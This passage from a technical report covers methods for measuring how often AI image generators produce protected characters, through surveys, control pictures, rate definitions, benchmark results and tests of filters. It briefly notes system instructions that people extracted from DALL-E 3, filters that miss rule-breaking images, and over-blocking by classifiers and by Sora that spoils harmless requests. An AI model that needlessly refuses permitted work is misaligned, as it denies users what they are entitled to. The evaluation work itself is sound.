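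The number of pictures matters as well as the number of people. If 300 people each see a different picture, their answers are close to independent. If ten people see each of 30 pictures, the answers cluster, because nearly everyone who sees an obvious Mario will say so. The variance then grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of people per picture and *ρ* is the correlation between the answers of two people who see the same one. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 300 answers are worth about 55 independent ones. The same applies to the control group, which needs a large set of pictures too.

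### The questions

The survey opens with "Who or what is this?" and an empty text box. Even an open question can contain a hint. Diamond and colleagues give the example of asking which company or store puts out a shirt, which reveals that the answer is a company or a store. "Which character is this?" would similarly reveal that the figure is an established character. Asking a follow-up such as "Anything else?" once does little harm, but repeating it suggests that the respondent hasn't found the right answer yet.

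The next question is about source or permission, for example, "Who, if anyone, do you think made or approved this picture?" It should cover what people think happened, not whether the maker needed permission.

After each answer, respondents give their reasons and rate how sure they are. The reasons are poor evidence of what caused an answer, but they help interpret ambiguous answers. Someone who writes "Mario, because of the M on his cap" has recognized more than someone who writes "Mario, because he's a plumber". The survey can use a seven-point scale for certainty, as Beebe and colleagues suggest. Respondents can't change earlier answers.

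Two people then sort the answers separately, using rules written beforehand and without knowing which group or picture each answer came from. "That Nintendo plumber" should count as Mario. "A Mario knock-off" needs its own category, because the respondent thought of Mario but decided that the picture wasn't him. "Luigi" counts only if the survey is about any protected character rather than just Mario. An evaluator who counts answers naming any character in the test group has to subtract answers naming any character in the control group.

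### Choosing the control pictures

One way to make control images is to hire artists to draw video game plumbers and tell them to avoid Mario. Subtracting the share of respondents who answer "Mario" for these drawings from the share who do so for the generated images corrects for people who would say "Mario" for any cartoon plumber and for the effects of the question's wording. But the artists may overcorrect and draw, for example, a plumber with green hair in a spacesuit. The control then lacks features that anyone may use, such as a moustache, which makes net recognition too high.

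To limit this bias, each artist could redraw one of the generated pictures, keeping the pose, background and style but replacing the figure with an original plumber. The drawings should also be as attractive as the generated pictures, since Diamond and colleagues warn that attractiveness can affect how familiar something seems. They cite a dispute over a football team's name, in which the court recognized that "Baltimore Horses" was less attractive than "Baltimore Colts".

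Drawings by artists who had received only the words "video game plumber" would serve as a human baseline, not as a correction for guessing.

Another option is to generate the comparison pictures with the same model, prompt and seeds while suppressing Mario, for instance by listing his name among the things the model should avoid. These pictures match the style of the test pictures more closely than drawings can, so the subtraction also removes any tendency respondents have to connect glossy computer-made cartoons with famous characters. Net recognition will still be too low if the suppressed pictures show Mario's cap and overalls, or too high if they show a realistic plumber instead of a cartoon. Many commercial services also don't let users fix the seed or list things to avoid.

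With either type of control, the evaluator should decide before the survey which features disqualify a control picture, such as an M on the cap. Pictures should not be removed afterward because respondents mistook them for Mario. The control group is meant to measure those mistakes, and removing them would inflate the result.

Control pictures from a different model with a licensed training set need the same check, since Alkhatib and colleagues got recognizable characters from one.

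The evaluator could also change one word of the prompt. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with real people. It paired the names of 1,269 public figures with invented names that look almost the same, such as "Jodie Foster" and "Jolie Fuster", and generated four pictures per name with each of four models. A model that has learned someone's face tends to draw it consistently, while the faces for an unfamiliar name vary more and look more like those for other names. A program using these two signs could tell real names from invented ones 79% of the time for one version of Stable Diffusion XL, and 90% of the time for the more famous half of the public figures.

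For "video game plumber", the equivalent might be "video game electrician", which would produce pictures with a similar style and similar working clothes. But those pictures couldn't be used to measure how many people call any plumber Mario, so net recognition would again be too high.

### Why the prompt is a poor control

The easiest control to run reuses the naming test, in which people see only the prompt and no picture. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for methods that remove concepts from image models, includes a small test of what people understand from the text alone. Four native English speakers read 94 indirect prompts and chose the matching concept from five options. They were right 91% of the time for short prompts and 93% for long ones. Random guessing would have scored 20%, but choosing from a list is much easier than answering an open question.

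People in the test group never see the prompt, so its association with the character can't influence their answers. Subtracting prompt readers' answers to remove that association therefore introduces an error. If 70% of prompt readers and 62% of image viewers named Mario, net recognition would be −8 points, even if most of the images plainly showed him. The error would be largest for the strongest indirect anchors, which are also the phrases most likely to give users a character they didn't ask for. The evaluator should therefore report the naming share separately.

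Redrawn pictures are probably the best main control. Suppressed outputs make a good second control where the system allows them, because the two have different weaknesses. If both controls give a similar result, neither the artists' caution nor a faulty suppression method is likely to explain that result.

### A worked example

Suppose that 300 people see generated pictures and another 300 see the artists' plumbers. In the test group, 186 people (62%) name Mario, and in the control group, 42 (14%) do. Net recognition is therefore 48 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is

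1.96 × √( [0.62 × 0.38 + 0.14 × 0.86] / 300 ) ≈ 0.07

or about 7 points, so the true figure is probably between 41 and 55.

This doesn't mean that 48% of the pictures show Mario. Let *q* be the share that do, *r* the share of viewers who recognize him in those pictures, and *g* the share who say "Mario" to any other plumber. Then

test group = *qr* + (1 − *q*)*g*

control group = *g*

net recognition = *q*(*r* − *g*)

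With *g* = 0.14, the survey result fits a system that draws Mario in 60% of its pictures, where 94% of viewers recognize him. It fits equally well if every picture shows a vaguer figure that 62% of viewers call Mario. The evaluator can distinguish these cases by showing each picture to several people. In the first case, nearly everyone would name Mario for some pictures and few would for the rest, while in the second, viewers would disagree about every picture. Showing each picture to several people causes the clustering described above, so the survey would need more people for the same margin of error.

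The certainty ratings provide another check. Suppose 150 of the 186 people in the test group who named Mario chose 6 or 7 on the seven-point scale, but only 12 of the 42 in the control group did. Counting only these confident answers lowers the test group's result from 62% to 50%, but net recognition falls only from 48 to 46 points. Most of the unsure people would have said "Mario" to the control pictures too, so subtracting the control group's result had already removed them.

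### When the control looks like Mario

The choice of control can change the result far more than sampling error does. In the following table, the test group's result is always 62%.

| Control pictures | Control group naming Mario | Net recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | 1% | 61 ± 6 points |
| Plumbers in other clothes | 14% | 48 ± 7 points |
| Plumbers in a red cap | 30% | 32 ± 8 points |
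| Plumbers with a red cap, moustache and blue overalls | 45% | 17 ± 8 points |

Landscape controls correct for little more than careless answers. At the other extreme, the plumbers in nearly full costume look so much like Mario that the subtraction removes much of the recognition it was supposed to isolate. A developer could use such a control to make a system that constantly draws Mario look fairly harmless.

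That control is still valid for the narrower question of how much the face, the build and the M add to a costume that already suggests Mario. The evaluator therefore has to decide before the survey which features any video game plumber may have. Readers need to see the control pictures and both groups' raw percentages to judge that decision.

### What respondents should know about the picture

The survey shouldn't mention that a picture may be a copy. In *Judging Similarity*, Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014) asked 152 people to rate the similarity of each of eight pairs of images from 1 to 7. They told about half the respondents that the creator of the newer work had copied the older one, and told the others that the creator hadn't known about the older one. The average rating was 4.61 in the first group and 4.28 in the second, although both groups saw the same pairs and were told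 to consider only the works themselves. The effect ranged from 0.69 points for one pair of rugs to zero for a pair based on *American Gothic*.

In a second experiment, respondents rated one pair of photographs from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.2 among those who read that the original photographer had spent two months preparing the shot, and 6.7 among those who read that the preparation had taken ten minutes. Reading that the copy had reduced sales of the original by over 60% made no difference. The effort result is less certain than it looks because the researchers dropped the sales question after seeing the first results and added more people to the effort comparison. Adding people after looking at the data makes a false positive more likely.

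Telling people that AI made an image may have a larger effect. Avery and Schuster, in *AI Artists on the Stand*, told 397 people that a company had commissioned advertising images in the style of a painter, either from a human designer or from an AI image generator. The images were identical, but agreement that the new image was substantially similar to the painter's work averaged 3.32 for the AI and 2.60 for the human, on a scale from 0 to 6. That difference is about twice the effect of mentioning copying in the 2014 study, which used a scale with the same number of steps but different images and questions. Lee and Moshirnia (2024), in *The AI Penalty*, also found that people were more likely to judge a work infringing if its description said AI had made it.

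The effect seems to depend on which work is labeled. Kamper et al. (2025) varied whether people thought a human or an AI had made the source material for a derivative artwork. This had hardly any effect on how transformed or creative they found the result, which depended most on the amount of visible change.

Pointing out specific features could also bias respondents. Lee expected people to find two works substantially similar more often when told what the alleged similarities are, and designed an experiment to test this. A recognition survey can avoid the problem by not mentioning features such as a cap or moustache.

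The main survey should not say who or what made the pictures, even if both groups would be told the same thing. The words "made by AI" might lead people to suspect copying when they see a figure that looks a lot like Mario but not when they see one that doesn't, so comparing the groups wouldn't necessarily cancel the effect of the words. If the pictures would normally carry an AI label, the evaluator can run a second test and control group with the label and compare the net results with and without it.

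### Checking the questions against brain scans

Brain imaging offers an unusual way to check whether a survey's wording has biased its answers. In *From scanner to court*, Zhang, Good and colleagues (2023) scanned the brains of 26 people as they looked at product packages, without telling them what the study was about. The brain responds less strongly to a picture if it has just processed a similar one, so the researchers showed rival products just before Reese's Peanut Butter Cups or OxiClean and measured how much the response dropped in a region that processes objects. They used the size of the drop to calculate a similarity index between 0 and 1.

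They also asked other people about the same products in three surveys. One had neutral wording, one favoured the brand owner by calling similar products "copycats", and one favoured the rival by calling companies that sue "trademark bullies". The table shows the correlation between each survey's results and the brain index, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Survey | Sweets | Cleaning products |
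|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Favouring the brand owner | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Favouring the rival | 0.17 | 0.09 |

The published significance levels imply that each correlation is based on only eight to ten products, so the exact values are very uncertain. But the neutral survey also came closest to the brain index on a different measure, and again when the team made the slanted surveys less blatant.

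The scans would be of limited use for generated characters because they measure visual similarity, and people can recognize Mario from behind in a picture that looks little like any they have seen. A cheaper check is to ask the opening question with two neutral wordings and see whether net recognition changes.

### Recognition without confusion or infringement

The survey asks about source separately because people who recognize Mario may not think Nintendo was involved, especially if they know the picture came from an image generator. In the worked example, perhaps only 54 people in the test group (18%) and 9 in the control group (3%) think Nintendo made or approved the picture. The net result would be 15 percentage points, less than a third of net recognition.

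Even those 15 points would apply only to a picture shown by itself on a screen. To measure likely confusion over a T-shirt, the evaluator would have to show potential buyers the shirt as a shop would display it, with its label and brand name. The measured confusion might be higher, because people expect characters on merchandise to be licensed, or lower, because the label names another company.

A high score for recognition or source does not settle whether a picture is substantially similar to a protected work. In May, Whitford (2026) reported in *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test* that US judges still require copyright owners to make a plausible case for substantial similarity when they sue over AI outputs. Hoag and colleagues state that their automated test for recognizable characters differs from the legal test.

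The survey's task also differs from a jury's, because respondents compare one picture with their memory of a character, while a jury compares two works side by side. In an example from Liu and colleagues, people gave a similarity score of 0 to a pair of images showing a green, muscular superhero in torn trousers and a green, muscular fantasy warrior. Yet some people shown only the warrior and asked who he is might well answer "the Hulk". A control group of other green warriors would reveal how many do.

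Respondents in Balganesh and colleagues' study saw the works side by side, but they only rated how similar the works were and did not judge whether the similarity was "substantial" enough to infringe. Manta, who co-wrote that study, has argued elsewhere for using surveys of a work's intended audience as evidence of infringement. Net recognition could contribute to that evidence, but someone would still have to determine how much of the recognition comes from expression that copyright protects.

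## From counts to rates, and the rates reported so far

After judging the pictures, the evaluator has a count of those that show a protected character. To turn that count into a rate, the evaluator has to choose what to divide by. Researchers have made different choices, which is one reason their published rates range from under 10% to 100%.

### Four rates from one set of pictures

Suppose a test has *P* prompts and makes *k* pictures from each. The simplest measure is the share of images:

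share of images = pictures with a character / (*P* × *k*)

Another is the share of prompts that produce a character at least once. If each picture from a prompt independently has a probability *q* of showing one, the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

This measure suits a service such as Midjourney, which shows the user four pictures at a time. A third measure, which the CopyCat team used, is the share of the listed characters that the system produces at all. The fourth is the incidence in use, Σ *w_p* *q_p*, which weights each prompt by how often real users type it.

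The following invented test has ten characters, five generic prompts that might lead to each one, and four pictures per prompt.

| Character | Hits from each prompt (out of 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Mario | 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Sonic | 4, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 8 of 20 |
| Boba Fett | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 of 20 |
| C-3PO, Elsa and Buzz Lightyear | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 for each | 3 of 60 |
| Four others | None | 0 of 80 |

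From the same results, a developer could truthfully report that 13.5% of the pictures (27 of 200) showed a protected character, and a critic could report 26%, because 13 of the 50 prompts produced one, or 60%, because six of the ten characters appeared. Suppose a log shows that only 2% of generic requests use one of those 13 prompts, each equally often, and that no other request ever produces a character. Those prompts produce a character 52% of the time on average, so about 1% of generic requests would produce one.

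Test size affects these measures differently. With ten pictures per prompt instead of four, the share of images would stay about the same, but the share of prompts would probably rise. The share of characters can only go up as the test grows, so it means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of attempts.

The formula for *k* pictures works for a single prompt, but it can't convert one overall rate into another. Across many prompts, it overstates the result because the hits cluster in a few of them. In the example, putting the average of 13.5% into the formula gives 44% for four pictures, but the true figure is 26%.

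Weights for the fourth measure have to come from real traffic. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent, sorts 2,000 general prompts into 16 subject areas, including "IP & Iconic Characters". The researchers based the mix on real traffic, but also set a minimum number of prompts for every area and deliberately kept some difficult ones, so an average over the set doesn't give the incidence in use. An evaluator would have to weight the rate in each area by that area's actual share of the traffic.

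### What refusals do to the denominator

A prompt can lead to a picture with a protected character, a picture without one, or no picture at all. If *H* of *N* prompts produce a character and the system refuses *B* of them, the evaluator can report

occurrence among all prompts = *H* / *N*

occurrence among answered prompts = *H* / (*N* − *B*)

Sony's benchmark uses the first version. Hoag and colleagues illustrate their results with four prompts for Wonder Woman, two of which name her, each run on 14 systems. The systems refused 15 of these 56 attempts and produced 41 pictures. The judge found a protected subject in 40 of the pictures, which is 71% of the attempts and 98% of the pictures.

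OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) shows how the choice can reverse a comparison. It gives no figure for characters, but the arithmetic would be the same. OpenAI tried to provoke images that break its rules on subjects such as violence and sex, in the standard mode and in a "thinking" mode that reasons before drawing.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
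| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Of those, missed by the filters | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of rule-breaking images | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The filters missed about three times as large a share of rule-breaking images in thinking mode as in the other mode. But thinking mode produced far fewer such images, so a user was about equally likely to receive one in either mode. Someone choosing a filter needs to know the share it misses, while someone choosing a product needs to know how often users receive rule-breaking images.

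OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* has a clearer format. For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of two new models, it reports that 77.0% of prompts led to a safe image, 21.9% to a block, and 1.09% to an unsafe image that the user would have seen. The three outcomes cover every prompt, so readers can calculate any rate they want. A character test could use the same format, but it should also count blocked generic requests as failures, because the system should have been able to draw what the user asked for.

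Refusal rates can also change within days. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reports that users of OpenAI's Sora video app freely made clips of SpongeBob and Pikachu in its first days, but about a week after launch were complaining of constant refusals, even for characters in the public domain. A test in the first week would have found a high occurrence rate and few refusals, while a test in the second week might have found the opposite.

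### The Sony benchmark

The largest set of published rates comes from Hoag and colleagues, who ran their 1,809 prompts on 14 systems in March 2026. The prompts cover 201 characters, celebrities and logos. The last column of the table below is the occurrence rate divided by the share of prompts the system answered.

| System | Refused | Occurrence, all prompts | Occurrence, answered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
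| Imagen 4 (Google) | 5% | 49% | 52% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 11% | 45% | 51% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 6% | 44% | 47% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (open) | 0% | 44% | 44% |
| Stable Image Core (Stability AI) | 1% | 42% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (Stability AI) | 1% | 41% | 41% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 40% | 48% |
| Stable Image Ultra (Stability AI) | 1% | 38% | 38% |
| PixArt-Sigma (open) | 0% | 35% | 35% |
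| FLUX.1-dev (open) | 0% | 34% | 34% |
| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | 31% | 19% | 28% |
| DALL-E 3 (OpenAI) | 11% | 18% | 20% |
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 50% | 17% | 34% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37% | 14% | 22% |

These rates are based on the judge's uncorrected answers, and its error rate on these pictures is unknown. Most systems have occurrence rates between 30% and 45%. Amazon's Titan and FLUX.1-dev have the same rate among the prompts they answered. Titan's rate across all prompts is half of FLUX.1-dev's only because Titan refused half the prompts.

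The last column is also biased, because filters don't refuse prompts at random. If Titan refused the prompts most likely to produce a character, its model's rate without the filters could be much higher than 34%. That rate could be anywhere from 17% of all prompts, if none of the refused prompts would have produced a protected subject, to 67%, if all of them would have. The fairest comparison of what two systems draw uses only the prompts that both answered.

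DALL-E 3 refused only 11% of prompts but had a lower occurrence rate than Runway's Gen-4, which refused 31%. A likely reason is that OpenAI's service rewrites prompts before generating images, partly to avoid copyrighted characters.

The refusal figures are slightly uncertain too. The systems returned only a notice that content had been filtered, so some refusals may have been unrelated to protected characters. Google's Nano Banana returned "unknown" errors instead, which the researchers counted as refusals. These errors occurred for 39% of the 30-word descriptions of celebrities and 4% of the keyword lists for the same people.

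Hoag and colleagues generated two pictures per prompt, but they define the occurrence rate as if each prompt produced at most one, and they don't explain how they combined the two. If a prompt counts as a hit when either picture shows a protected subject, a reported 34% could mean that as few as 17% of the pictures do. If they averaged over pictures instead, up to 68% of prompts could have produced a hit. The ranking of the systems would probably be similar either way, but readers need to know which method was used before comparing these rates with another study's.

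### Separating characters from celebrities and logos

The prompts without names are closer to accidental use, although most still describe one particular subject. Their average refusal rate was 7% to 8%, and their average occurrence rate was 27% to 28%. These averages combine very different subjects. The next table gives the results for 60-word descriptions and keyword lists, averaged over the 14 systems.

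| Category | Subjects | Refused | Occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superheroes and villains | 38 | 15% | 47–48% |
| Comic, cartoon and manga characters | 43 | 8–9% | 27% |
| Video game characters | 35 | 8% | 28% |
| Logos | 39 | 1–2% | 31–34% |
| Celebrities | 46 | 4–6% | 7–8% |

The first three categories contain 116 fictional characters. Weighted by the number of prompts, their average occurrence rate is about 34%, and their refusal rate is about 10%. The overall average is lower mainly because of the celebrities, some of whose descriptions would fit thousands of people. The 34% isn't purely a rate for characters, because the judge also counts a logo on an original superhero's costume.

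The systems varied widely within each category. For 60-word descriptions of video game characters, the occurrence rate was 9% for Nova Canvas and 44% for Imagen 3. Titan's rate was 17% for superheroes described at the same length, but it refused 66% of those prompts, and half of the prompts it answered produced a protected subject.

Prompts that name the subject had an average occurrence rate of about 50%, but the rate varied with how often systems refused these prompts. The two Amazon systems and Runway's refused about 80% of them, and most of the prompts they accepted were for logos. Systems that refused fewer than 15% produced protected subjects much more often.

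More popular subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as less popular ones, though the judge may have exaggerated this gap. Refusals were only 1.2 times as common for the more popular subjects. Hoag and colleagues had expected a larger difference in refusals, since a developer listing forbidden names would presumably start with the famous ones.

Sony has a stake in the results. It develops AI and owns characters, including Aloy from its *Horizon* games, who is in the benchmark. Three of the 12 researchers work for the parent company and the others for its research arm, Sony AI. None of the 14 systems tested is Sony's. A company that licenses characters may benefit when other companies' generators look bad, so a repeat of the test by someone else would be useful. The judge is an open model and the researchers published its full instructions, which makes the test easier to repeat.

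### Six characters with five inspectors

An earlier, much smaller study from Sony AI found higher rates. In April 2024, Wang and colleagues tested Spider-Man, Iron Man, the Hulk, Mario, Batman and Superman. For each character and type of prompt, they generated 100 pictures with each open image model but only 20 with each commercial service. Five people who knew the characters judged whether each picture was similar to the target character.

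When the prompt named the character, nearly every rate was above 90%, and most were 100%. For descriptions without the name, the average over the six characters was:

| System | Average for descriptions |
|---|---|
| Midjourney | 93% |
| Stable Video Diffusion 1.1 | 77% |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 73% |
| DALL-E 3 through Microsoft Designer | 73% |
| Stable Diffusion XL-turbo | 62% |
| DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT | 56% |
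| Stable Diffusion XL | 54% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32% |

These rates must be averages of the five inspectors' verdicts rather than shares of images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a rate of 57.2% for Spider-Man, which is impossible with one yes-or-no result for each of 100 images but matches 286 yes verdicts out of 500. A rate of 60% could therefore mean that all five inspectors recognized the character in 60% of the images, or that three of the five recognized it in every image.

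The figures for commercial services are also imprecise. Mario appeared in 35% of the pictures from ChatGPT, but there were only 20 pictures, so the margin of error is about 21 percentage points. Collecting five opinions on each picture doesn't reduce it much.

### Prompts that had already worked

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports even higher rates, for 143 Disney characters, 60 Pokémon and the logos of 200 companies. The benchmark also covers other kinds of unwanted image, including violent and pornographic ones. Across eight open models, 82% to 94% of the prompts for cartoon characters succeeded, as did 53% to 98% of those for logos.

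Three features of the design raise these rates. The first is that the researchers told GPT-4o to include the character's name in each prompt. A simple search for names later caught every cartoon prompt in the set.

They then generated four images from each prompt, two with Stable Diffusion 3 and two with FLUX, and dropped the prompt if the intended character or logo didn't appear. Because the remaining prompts were chosen for succeeding, a 90% success rate among them doesn't show how often prompts in general succeed.

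Finally, a prompt counts as a hit if at least one of its two images does. Stable Diffusion 3's 90% rate for cartoon characters could therefore mean that as few as 45% of the images were hits. If the two images were independent and every prompt were equally effective, about 69% of the images would be hits.

### Rates for video

For video, the evaluator must also choose whether to count clips or frames. If Mario walks through the background for one second of a five-second clip, he is in 20% of the frames, but the user has still received a clip with Mario in it. The share of clips containing the character is therefore the better main figure, and the evaluator can also report how long the character is visible.

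Few researchers have published rates for video. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Stable Video Diffusion's rates for descriptions ranged from 46% for Iron Man to 90% for Superman. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* also reports that keywords could lead the video model VideoFusion to draw characters that the prompt didn't name. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026.

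A newer collection, *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026), can't be used to calculate a rate because its creators chose the proportions. To test detection programs, they made 250 clips from pictures of copyrighted subjects and 250 from text alone. They assumed that the second group contained no copyrighted content because the video model was not shown a reference picture. But the model may have learned some characters during training, and a detector that correctly spotted one in the second group would be marked wrong.

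### Which rates can be compared

The main studies of characters differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Characters | Name in the prompt? | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCat | 50 | No | Characters, with one picture each | 48% for Playground v2.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | 6 | No | Inspectors' verdicts | 32% to 93%, depending on the system |
| Zhang and colleagues | 203 | Yes | Prompts with a hit in either of two pictures | 82% to 94%, depending on the model |
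| Hoag and colleagues | 116 | No | All prompts, including refused ones | About 34% on average |

None of these is a rate for generic requests.

*Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* uses the same 50 characters as CopyCat and also divides hits by the number of characters. The two sets of rates are still hard to compare directly, because one uses human judges and the other uses GPT-4V, and PixArt is the only model that both tested.

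DALL-E 3's rate is 56% in the 2024 study of six characters and 18% in Sony's benchmark, but differences in the characters, the prompts and the treatment of refusals can explain part of the gap. Five of the six characters in the older study are superheroes, and the average rate for descriptions of those five was 60% through ChatGPT. In Sony's benchmark, DALL-E 3's rate for 60-word descriptions of superheroes was 39%, or 50% after excluding the 22% of prompts that were refused. This comparison reduces the gap from 38 percentage points to 10, assuming the older figures leave out refusals, which Wang and colleagues don't mention. The rest could come from Sony's less famous superheroes, such as Zatanna, from the different judges, or from a real change in the system.

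Comparisons within one study are much safer, because every system gets the same prompts and the same judge. They are also more precise if the evaluator compares the systems prompt by prompt. OpenAI did this with McNemar's test, which ignores prompts where both systems have the same outcome. Suppose system A draws a character for 30 prompts where B doesn't, and B draws one for 10 where A doesn't. If the systems were equally good, each of those 40 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.2%.

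Measuring small rates requires large samples, even with this method. GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst showed users unsafe images for 1.09% of prompts, compared with 1.64% for the previous version, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rate in the previous version's card was 0.9% of images, probably on a different set of prompts.

### Many pictures of the same character

A margin of error calculated from the number of pictures is usually too small, because pictures of the same character tend to succeed or fail together. A model will draw Mario from most of the prompts that describe him if it has learned him well, and will never draw Zatanna if it hasn't learned her. The correction, as for several viewers of one survey picture, is to divide the number of pictures by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is now the number of pictures per character and *ρ* is the correlation between two of them.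 Sony's benchmark has nine prompts per subject and two pictures per prompt, so *m* is 18. Nobody has published the correlation, but 0.3 is plausible. With that value, the 3,618 pictures from a system that refuses nothing would be equivalent to about 590 independent ones, and the margin of error for an occurrence rate of 34% would be 3.8 percentage points instead of 1.5.

Making more pictures of the same characters hardly helps, as the following table shows for a correlation of 0.3.

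| Subjects | Pictures of each | Total pictures | Equivalent independent pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 18 | 3,618 | 593 |
| 201 | 36 | 7,236 | 629 |
| 402 | 18 | 7,236 | 1,186 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 20 |

Doubling the number of pictures per subject adds 6% more information, while doubling the number of subjects adds 100%. The last row matches the 2024 study of six characters. Its 600 pictures per open model provide a lot of information about those six characters but very little about characters in general. One hundred pictures is a reasonable number for the narrower question of how often Stable Diffusion XL draws Superman from that kind of description.

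The evaluator can calculate a margin of error without guessing the correlation. A computer selects 201 subjects at random from the list of 201, allowing repeats, and calculates the rate from all the pictures of those subjects. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the rates give a margin of error that accounts for the clustering. The same procedure works for the difference between two systems, and it is safer than McNemar's test when several prompts concern the same character. The procedure is unreliable with only a handful of characters.

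This margin accounts only for chance in which subjects were on the list. Sony's researchers used a language model to generate their list, so it isn't a random sample of all protected characters, and no formula can correct for those missing from the model's output.

### When no character appears

A test of real users' prompts may well find no characters at all, but that doesn't mean the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no hits in *n* independent pictures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately

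*p* = 3 / *n*

When none of 4,000 pictures shows a protected character, the upper bound on the rate is 0.075%. That result is consistent with a service producing up to 750,000 pictures with a protected character in every billion.

That bound assumes 4,000 independent pictures. Stability AI's 4,000 pictures per model in the *Getty* case came from only 1,000 prompts. Pictures from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the bound should be looser:

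| Correlation between pictures from one prompt | Equivalent independent pictures | Upper bound per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 750 |
| 0.3 | 2,105 | About 1,400 |
| 0.5 | 1,600 | About 1,900 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

A test with no hits can't be used to estimate the correlation, because every picture has the same result. The cautious choice is to assume a correlation of 1 and count prompts instead of pictures, which gives a bound of 3,000 per million. An evaluator who can make 4,000 pictures should therefore make one from each of 4,000 prompts, if the log has that many. Prompts from the same user may also be near-copies of each other, in which case it is better to take one prompt per user.

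A single hit leaves the rate very uncertain. One protected character in 4,000 independent pictures is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 6 to 1,400 per million. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million independent pictures without a hit. A judge that wrongly flagged one picture in 10,000 would flag about 300 of those pictures, and people would have to check each one.

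## Testing filters and other mitigations

A filter can lower the measured rate of protected characters by refusing more requests, so a test has to count both the characters it stops and the harmless requests it spoils. Outsiders can rarely test a commercial service's filters separately, because they see only the final picture or a refusal. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives no miss rate for characters. Most published evidence comes from open models to which researchers added their own versions of the safeguards.

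### Name lists and prompt classifiers

The first check is usually on the prompt's text. A list of forbidden names misses generic requests, and it can also block too much. Snow White, for instance, appears in a fairy tale that the Brothers Grimm published in 1812 as well as in Disney's film. *InGuard*, a paper from Alibaba, tested five open models on 498 prompts that named her, and only 37% to 66% of the pictures, depending on the model, showed Disney's version. A name filter would have blocked the other pictures too, although some of them may have resembled Disney's version, because the judge accepted only close matches.

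A classifier reads the whole prompt, so it can catch descriptions of characters. Besides the language model described earlier, the CopyCat team tested a program that compares the prompt with a database of character descriptions. It flagged 91.3% of the descriptions of protected characters and 4.4% of the ordinary prompts, slightly worse than the language model's 93.7% and 3.3%. The test set contained equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt, and a larger share of flags would be wrong if descriptions of protected characters were rarer. If they made up only 1% of a service's prompts, the language model would correctly flag about 940 of every 100,000 prompts and wrongly flag about 3,300, so more than three quarters of the flagged prompts would be harmless.

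The team didn't test either classifier on generic requests, which are harder to classify. The phrase "video game plumber" is harmless in itself, and whether it produces Mario depends on the image model. A classifier trained only on text can't identify which phrases a particular model associates with a character. The developer could find out by generating pictures from common generic phrases and recording the results, but would have to repeat this for each new model.

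*InGuard*'s classifier works on the image model's own numerical version of the prompt. It sorted 98.2% to 98.8% of prompts correctly by character, compared with 97.2% and 96.1% for two separate language models. However, all the test prompts for the five characters it was supposed to catch mention them by name.

In the same experiment, the measured over-blocking depends heavily on the definition of a harmless prompt. The classifier flagged only 4% to 7% of the prompts that the researchers had labelled harmless, but 35% to 47% of those that would have produced a harmless picture without any filter, because many prompts look risky and still lead to an acceptable image. These figures also cover pornography and gore, and a flag in *InGuard* often leads to a modified picture instead of a refusal. In a system that refuses every flagged prompt, users would lose the 35% to 47% of acceptable pictures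 whose prompts were flagged.

### Rewriting the prompt

To imitate the rewriting step in OpenAI's DALL-E 3, the CopyCat team gave GPT-4 instructions that other people had extracted from the service. These may not match OpenAI's real instructions exactly. GPT-4 had to avoid copyrighted characters and describe "a specific different character" in about 60 words. When the original prompt was just a character's name, rewriting reduced the number of characters that Playground v2.5 produced from 30.3 of 50 to 14.3, on average over three runs.

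So many characters probably remained because the rewritten prompts still described them after removing their names. GPT-4 turned "Mario" into a sturdy middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls, inspired by classic video games. Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024) used the same instructions in *Tackling GenAI Copyright Issues* and got a version that even kept the white M on the hat.

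Rewrites that failed to keep the character out of the image contained more of the words that often occur with its name in image captions. They included an average of 0.67 of the top five such words, compared with 0.39 for rewrites that succeeded. The CopyCat team also made 100 rewrites for each character and ranked them by how close their embeddings were to the name's. The closest rewrites produced 20 characters, and the most distant produced 12. A developer could therefore get better results by choosing the most distant of several rewrites, but would first have to identify the character to avoid.

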